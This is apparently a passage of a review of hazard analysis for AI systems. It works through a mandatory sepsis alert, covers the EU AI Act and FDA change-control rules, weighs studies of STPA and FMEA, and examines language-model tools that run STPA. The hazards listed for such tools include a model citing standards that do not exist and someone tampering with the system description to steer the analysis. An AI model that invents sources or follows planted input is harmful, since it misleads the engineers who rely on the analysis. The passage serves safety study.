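An analyst who marked only the loops would miss some of the people a change affects. Suppose a manager has cut the night staff because she believes the alert monitors the infants. She never sees an alarm and has no direct link to the model, but her staffing decision may become unsafe if the developers retrain the model and it misses more cases. The analyst can find this risk only by asking who holds beliefs about the alert.

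To keep the marking from spreading across the whole map, the analyst can stop at controllers whose actions remain safe and do not need to change. If the manager has to restore the night shift, the analyst treats that as a new change and marks the controllers it affects.

The analyst can check the losses last when a change is small, but for a new use she should begin with the losses and boundary, or she may have to repeat the other steps.

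### Running it: the alert becomes mandatory

Suppose clinicians used to be able to ignore the sepsis alert, but the hospital now requires them to order a blood culture within an hour of every alert. The regression and its threshold stay the same. Rismani and colleagues drew separate maps of the optional and the mandatory alert. The steps between the two maps, the policy's details and the figures here are illustrative.

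The analyst logs the change as a decision by hospital management, then checks the list and finds that the old analysis assumed that clinicians would screen out false alarms. The policy deliberately breaks that assumption.

The alarm affects the clinician, who sends orders to the laboratory and treats the infant, so the analyst marks all of these loops on the map, along with the link from management to the clinician. She then looks for other controllers with beliefs about the alarm. One is the development team, which chose the alarm threshold assuming that a clinician would look at the infant before deciding on a test. The team's process model is now out of date, even though the team has changed nothing.

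The analyst asks the four questions again, starting with the threshold. In a hypothetical month, the ward has 50 alarms, 5 of them for infants with sepsis. Under the optional policy, clinicians ordered a culture after 4 of the true alarms and 15 of the false ones. The analyst assumes that 3% of samples from infants without sepsis are contaminated and look positive.

| After an alarm, per month | Optional | Mandatory |
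|---|---|---|
| Cultures for infants with sepsis | 4 | 5 |
| Cultures for infants without sepsis | 15 | 45 |
| All cultures | 19 | 50 |
| Contaminated samples that look positive | 0.45 | 1.35 |

Each month, the policy gets one more infant with sepsis tested promptly, but it also adds 30 blood draws from infants without sepsis. Contamination will make about 0.9 more samples a month look positive, which may lead to needless antibiotics. A hospital could reasonably accept this, since untreated sepsis can kill. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the alert is meant to sound before a culture can reliably show the disease.

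A threshold that was acceptable for optional advice may be too low for a compulsory test, so the development team has to reconsider it before the policy starts.

The clinician's orders also need another look. She is now less likely to omit a culture after an alarm but more likely to omit one when there is no alarm. Rismani and colleagues note that diagnosis may be delayed when a physician assumes the risk is low because no alert has sounded. A rule about alarms may encourage that assumption, since staff can easily take it to mean that infants without an alarm need no test.

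The analysis now includes the alarm and management's policy as control actions. Rismani and colleagues note that the alarm could fail to sound, or could sound falsely, late or too often. The policy can also be unsafe.

| New control action | How it is unsafe | Context |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm requires a culture | Not given | The infant has sepsis, and the clinician is waiting for an alarm |
| | Given | A sensor has slipped, and the infant is well |
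| | Given too late | The infant's condition is already getting worse |
| | Repeated for too long | The clinician has taken a culture and is waiting for the result |
| Management requires staff to follow the alarm | Given | The threshold still dates from the optional alert |
| | Continued for too long | The developers have changed the model, and nobody has checked the new version |

**Revising scenarios and requirements.** Rismani and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which clinicians ignore or disable an alert because its alarms are so often false or of little value. Under the new policy, tired clinicians may instead obey every alarm without examining the infant. An incident report would then show full compliance, even though the clinicians had not used their judgment.

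The analyst could write four requirements:

- The development team must review the threshold before the policy takes effect.
- A clinician who has examined the infant may decline the test and must record why.
- Staff must continue their usual examinations of infants without an alarm.
- Management must suspend the policy when the alert is out of service or the developers have changed the model without a review.

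Letting clinicians decline a test assumes that they will do so only after an examination. In a similar case from aviation, described by Leveson, designers let pilots switch off the collision-avoidance system's instructions to manoeuvre, assuming that pilots would do so only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. Somebody has to check whether such assumptions hold in practice. The ward could count how often clinicians decline a test. If they decline very often, the threshold may be too low, and if they almost never decline, they may have stopped thinking about the alarms.

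The five losses still fit, since "injury" covers the harm from extra blood draws and needless antibiotics. The analyst has to widen the boundary to include hospital management, which Rismani and colleagues' clinical map leaves out, and should probably add the nurses who draw the blood.

### What a dynamic safety case adds

A hospital might prefer an analysis that updates itself, such as a dynamic safety case. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A dynamic one links the argument to current evidence, so a claim loses its support when the evidence changes.

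Diemert and Weber apply this idea to systems that adapt while running. For example, before raising its dose limit, an artificial pancreas would add to the safety case evidence that the patient's recent glucose readings justify the higher limit. If engineers could not approve a change in advance, the device would assess the change and add the result to the safety case.

This makes review faster, because no analyst can check an insulin pump's settings every few minutes. It also makes the consequences of a broken assumption easier to see. A list of indicators may show that nobody is examining alarms, but a safety case also shows which conclusion depended on someone examining them.

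But someone must first identify the hazards and the conditions that make each option safe. STPA can supply these, so a dynamic safety case builds on a hazard analysis rather than replacing it. Diemert and Weber's own method is a hazard analysis that engineers do at design time.

The monitoring also has to work. Diemert and Weber criticise earlier methods for overlooking how the software in charge of adaptations could itself contribute to a hazard. Faulty evidence is another problem. If the glucose monitor reads too high and the safety case uses the same readings, the case may approve a dangerous dose, so it would need an independent source, such as an occasional finger-prick test.

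In the mandatory sepsis alert example, a safety case that tracked only the model's accuracy and the alert's uptime would also not reflect the new policy. It would do so only if someone had included the claim that clinicians may decline a test and had arranged to check it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. If a company sold the sepsis alert as a medical device, the alert would probably count as high-risk.

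Article 9 requires providers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating. They must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, in which providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, then use those data to look for other risks.

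These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the EU's device rules, so manufacturers will need to check which requirements apply when they release a product.

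Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

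A provider could therefore retrain the sepsis model without a new assessment if it had described the retraining and its limits beforehand. Extending an alert approved for very preterm infants to infants born at term would normally change its intended purpose and require a new assessment.

Article 9 does not require a control structure or specify a method of hazard analysis. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The provider must consider the training it can expect users to have and the setting in which it can expect them to use the system, but does not have to map night staffing at each hospital.

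Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to such a map. It requires public bodies and some other organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, the people it may affect, the human oversight, and the arrangements for complaints. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment. A bare "Yes" in an algorithm register would not show whether a city had done so. Even this assessment need not show who can correct a fault or whether complaints reach them. Article 27 would probably not cover Avola itself, because the Act is not meant to apply to software that only executes rules written by people.

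### What the FDA lets manufacturers change

The proposal to approve changes in advance, which Feng and colleagues examined in 2019, became law in the United States in December 2022, when Congress allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

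The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of its review of the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

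The risk assessment should compare each modified version with the original device and consider the combined effect of all modifications. This offers some protection against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which each update looked acceptable compared with the previous one.

Changes made under a plan must keep the device's intended use, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may need a new submission. For most devices, a change outside a plan generally needs a submission only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use.

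The table applies both sets of rules to the sepsis alert, assuming a company sells it as a regulated device. The table is an interpretation, and a regulator could decide differently in a particular case.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model within limits set in advance | No new assessment if the original one covered the change | No new submission if the authorised plan covers the change |
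| The manufacturer retrains the model outside those limits | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The manufacturer extends the alert to infants born at term | New assessment, normally | New submission, normally |
| The hospital makes the alert mandatory | Usually no new assessment, unless this alters the intended purpose | Usually no new submission |
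| The hospital cuts its night staff | No new assessment | No new submission |

Neither set of rules requires a map of the whole system. The FDA's guidance covers how a modification affects the rest of the device, which does not include the nurses. A manufacturer could promise that an update will keep the number of alerts below a fixed limit, but a limit that suits one hospital may be too high for another with fewer nurses.

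A manufacturer may use STPA to meet either set of requirements, and a hospital may add its own analysis. The hospital's analysis matters most for the last two rows of the table, because the manufacturer may never hear about a new ward policy or a smaller night shift. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. The hospital may discover a problem through these duties once the policy is in force, but they do not require it to redraw the control structure before introducing the policy.

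## What the analyses have found, missed and cost

The evidence on what a hospital would gain from spending hours on its own analysis comes mostly from small studies, and very little of it concerns harm. These studies measure opinions of the methods, the length of the lists analysts produce, or how closely those lists match an expert's.

### First impressions in the industry

Rismani and colleagues interviewed their 30 practitioners between June and August 2022. Four of the six companies were larger multinationals, and only two participants were engineers. The interviewer used a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed.

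The participants liked the structure, because they had no standard process for assessing social and ethical risks. Several thought FMEA took too little account of the setting in which people use a model. They found STPA better at showing how a model fits into a larger decision, although an ethicist objected that the map replaces social phenomena with insufficient proxies. Participants also asked how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

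Most of the obstacles participants described were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for papers, and a hazard analysis can delay both. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence of how it worked.

These interviews can't show whether the method finds hazards, because participants could only judge whether it sounded useful after a five-minute explanation. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and they ran out of time to comment properly on loss scenarios. An earlier study by Martelaro and others, with eight participants, was less favourable. According to Rismani and colleagues, it concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems. Both studies found that weak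 incentives and the pace of the industry hinder hazard analysis.

### Two methods applied to one image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. One lead analyst carried out both analyses for each of three parts of the system, and three co-authors commented on her drafts. She drew on workshops and interviews, probably the same ones as in PHASE's storyboarding case.

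| Part of the system | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals happen to be equal, and the analyst did not intend either list to be complete. In the case of the training data, for example, she examined only four of the six control actions on her map.

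The lists differ more in content, though both include a filter for non-English text that also removes new English words. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the generator might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. With FMEA, the analyst took the filtering steps one by one and considered how each could remove too little or too much. With STPA, she also found failures between people, such as ethical requirements that reach the product team too late, because the map included the teams. She could have found the late requirements with FMEA if she had listed "deliver the requirements" as a step, so part of the difference comes from what she chose to list.

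The comparison can't show which method finds more. The same person did both with the same information, so anything she noticed during one analysis could help her with the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and experts might have got more out of both methods.

The researchers checked the findings against published work. Many matched known problems, and a few seemed to be new. This check cannot distinguish a new hazard from an imaginary one, because neither appears in the literature. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that full validation is hard when an analysis predicts failures that have not happened yet.

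### Comparisons outside AI

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

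| Mean result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The students took about 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but listed roughly 36% more requirements, so each requirement took slightly less time. They used nearly all of the two hours, so some groups may have stopped because time ran out. They did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use.

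Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Here the total includes only what the students wrote down, so a hazard that every group missed does not lower any group's score. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if no two methods produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. In either case, the figure measures how much each group wrote, and a trivial requirement raises it as much as one that would prevent a crash.

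No group analysed the same system twice, so the comparison avoids one weakness of the image-generator study. But it is based on nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

There is also some evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a comparison in which Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

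*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises other researchers' comparisons of hazard analysis methods. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA was the method that covered the most important hazards. Another team tried STPA, FMEA, FRAM and HAZOP on automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in all four. Researchers who compared STPA with bowtie analysis for mobile robots judged STPA superior but still recommended using both. A hospital could reasonably combine methods too, using FMEA for the data feed and STPA for the ward.

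### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

If the result depends heavily on the analyst, a hospital that repeats an analysis may not be able to tell whether a new hazard on this year's list arose since last year or last year's analyst overlooked it.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) tests STPA and two related methods for intra-rater reliability (whether the same person gets the same result on a second occasion) and validity (how closely the results match a reference analysis). STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

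Even a careful analyst may produce a different list the second time they analyse an unchanged ward. This is a reason to start a re-analysis from the old list and record why each entry was added or removed. With a fresh list, readers couldn't tell whether the system had changed or the analyst had noticed different things.

Results for accident investigation are similar. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and Walker tested CAST, STPA's counterpart for accidents that have already happened, along with two other methods. Measured against an expert analysis, all three achieved moderate results, which Hulme and colleagues judged unsatisfactory. A low score against an expert shows that the choice of analyst matters, but it does not prove that the analyst was wrong, since experts overlook things too.

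Simple percentages can hide how much. Suppose two analysts each check 100 combinations of a control action and a way it could be unsafe. Each marks ten as hazardous, but only five are the same. They agree about those five and about the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%, although each missed half of what the other found. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

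kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked ten at random would agree on 82% of the combinations on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Together, these two analysts found 15 hazards. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to notice, the overlap suggests a total of about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5), including about five that neither found. In practice, analysts tend to overlook the same obscure hazards, so the number missed is probably higher.

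Combining lists seems to help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports on a test of Net-HARMS, another method for analysing whole work systems. Individual participants' results matched an expert analysis poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled them. This supports Rismani and colleagues' advice in PHASE to use a varied group of analysts, though the study did not test STPA.

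None of these studies measured agreement between analysts of an AI system, and no other published study appears to have done so. Agreement could well be lower for AI systems because, even before they consider hazards, analysts can disagree about whether an alert is a controller or feedback.

### Whether the hazards are real, and whether finding them helps

Two analysts could agree completely about a hazard that never occurs, so agreement doesn't show that a method predicts real trouble. Diemert and Weber suggest testing this by comparing the causes that analysts listed with the events that people report over a system's life. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes a similar test of FMEA in a hospital. Two teams analysed the use of the same two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with observations of the process and with the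 hospital's incident reports.

Incident reports are incomplete, and they can also make a correct prediction look false, because a hazard that the hospital removed after the analysis should cause no incidents. For AI systems, even this imperfect comparison between predicted hazards and reported incidents is missing. The sepsis model in PHASE was not yet guiding care, and the image-generator and Avola studies did not track which hazards occurred.

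The evidence that hazard analysis reduces harm is indirect. In their interview study, Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as medical devices and aerospace. But they add that its adoption in industries such as medical devices and cars came with new regulation and changes inside organisations. It is hard to separate the effect of hazard analysis from the effects of these changes, and even harder to isolate the effect of repeating it. To measure the benefit of repetition, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals that do and do not repeat the analysis after changes, which none of the studies here did.

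### Should the analysis include probabilities?

STPA lists scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so a hospital that can afford to meet only one of ten safety requirements gets little help in choosing which one.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts should build scenarios and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each. They argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions that trade risks against costs and benefits. They include STPA among the tools for building scenarios, so the estimates would supplement it. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

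Touzet and colleagues also criticise people who have numbers but no scenarios. AI developers mostly publish scores for what their models can do. Touzet and colleagues call such a score an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and how many people would suffer.

The usual objection is that the data for good estimates don't exist. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that a lack of data on software failure rates and human errors makes quantitative assessment difficult. One practitioner in the interviews had the same trouble with social harms and said, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely." Even in aviation, an official estimate can be badly wrong, as the one for the Boeing 787 batteries was.

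Small errors in probability estimates also multiply along a scenario. Suppose an infant dies only if four things happen in a row: the clinician misreads the alarm, orders the wrong test, no colleague notices, and treatment comes too late. If the estimate for each step is too low by a factor of three, the estimated probability of death is too low by a factor of 81. The analyst can't treat the steps as independent either, because a busy night makes both a misread alarm and an inattentive colleague more likely.

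Touzet and colleagues accept that data are sparse, uncertainty is deep and rare extreme events matter a great deal. They propose questioning experts in a structured way, checking how accurate those experts' estimates usually are, and using methods that account for dependence between steps. They also allow rough categories where precise numbers aren't feasible. In support, they cite nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, which all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. The comparison with AI is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, developers have no complete blueprint of how a large model works.

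How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose experts think that misread alarms cause between 2 and 10 late diagnoses a year, and that unnoticed breakdowns of the alert cause between 0.01 and 0.5. Even with such wide ranges, the hospital can see that it should address misread alarms first, if the remedies cost about the same. If the second range were 0.1 to 8, the two ranges would overlap and the hospital could not tell which problem to address first.

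Rough ranges therefore seem worth adding to an STPA when a hospital has to set priorities. Someone may delete a scenario because its estimate is low, and then nobody will notice if a change in the system makes it likely. Keeping every scenario on the list, however low its estimate, mostly avoids this.

FMEA scores are judgments, not probabilities, and raters can differ considerably. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a radiotherapy study, individual risk priority numbers went up to 320 in one group, while the highest average across raters was 207. Some of that gap is inevitable, because an average can't exceed the highest individual score. In another radiotherapy study, *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, only 5% of risk priority numbers differed significantly between two groups with different amounts of training.

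Some researchers have begun to combine the two approaches for machine learning. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle and proposed linking its hazards in a Bayesian network, which calculates how the probability of one event depends on others. They describe the network as an initial solution.

STPA's contribution to understanding loss of control over advanced AI has so far been a structured set of prompts for finding causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats the use of STPA for systems that match or exceed human capabilities as an open question on which there can be no evidence yet.

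### What repetition costs

The lead analyst of the image generator spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each part of the system. An STPA of all three parts would therefore take 30 to 36 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. Repeating it for each of GPT-4o's five major updates would take 150 to 180 hours, about a month's work for one person. A company with hundreds of millions of users could staff that and more thorough analyses too. The incentives that practitioners complained about seem to be a bigger obstacle than the time required.

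Hospital staff have little time for hazard analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent care in which staff proposed 19 topics for an FMEA and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven topics because the participants had no time and three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary. One unit was interested but found no suitable process. Three of the eight completed analyses concerned recent changes to an existing process, so staff did see the value of re-examining a process after a change.

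### Can language models make it cheaper?

Researchers have been testing language models as assistants for STPA since at least 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced analysts coded every word of a model's answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They measured their agreement only after discussing the answers, so the figure doesn't show how much they would have agreed independently.

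Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for their hiking-trail recommender. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated some of the results without a systematic analysis, such as the system recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

The work then moves from writing hazards to reading them. At one minute each, a person would need more than 19 hours to read 1,159 hazards. Hong and colleagues had the model merge similar ones under human supervision, which left 50, still far more than the two to six recommended to beginners in PHASE. They then designed controls for three of the 50. Because this is a worked example in a position paper, it shows that a model can produce a long list with little human effort, but not whether that list is better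 than one written by a person who knows the trails.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs STPA with language models, and then applied STPA to such tools. Their software creates an empty slot for each combination of a control action and one of the four ways it could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it cannot skip any. But what it writes can still be wrong, and a control action missing from the map gets no slot.

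Turning the method on the tool revealed hazards of its own:

- The model cites a safety standard that does not exist or does not apply.
- It writes a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".
- The software does not log a request to the model, so nobody can trace where a result came from.
- Different parts of a report come from different versions of the model without anyone knowing.
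- Someone tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis.
- An engineer emails a report that still contains unresolved errors.

Changes in model version are a particular problem for re-analysis. If the supplier has updated the language model since last year, a new entry on the hospital's list may reflect the update rather than a change on the ward. Tetteh and colleagues therefore record the model, its settings and its instructions for every run.

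They call these instructions a constitution. It includes 21 principles for how the model should write an analysis. On 20 adversarial test cases not used in writing them, these principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. Another eight principles govern the software around the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A hospital that chose a weaker model to save money could therefore get a noticeably poorer analysis.

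The researchers also report that the tool suddenly seemed to cover all of the principles in an early trial, but that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. In the repeated test, the models raised the most hazards of AI tools when they had no constitution.

Agreement between language models was also difficult to measure. The first version of the tool compared entries by their identifiers, so it counted models as disagreeing completely when they had only given the same controller different names. Comparing entries by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than comparing them by shared words. Agreement between the automatic checks, a language model acting as judge and a program that scans for key phrases, was also low, with a kappa of 0.39.

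Across models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An expert spending three minutes on each would need about nine hours for 183, nearly as long as the image generator's analyst needed for one part of her system by hand. The tool may still be worthwhile if the longer list contains something important, but these measurements don't show whether it does.

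Tetteh and colleagues added a safeguard against careless use. If the automatic checks find errors, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer gives a written reason. The checks look for faults such as vague wording, overconfidence and unverified standards. They can't confirm that nurses mute the alert on busy nights, so someone who knows the ward still has to review the list.
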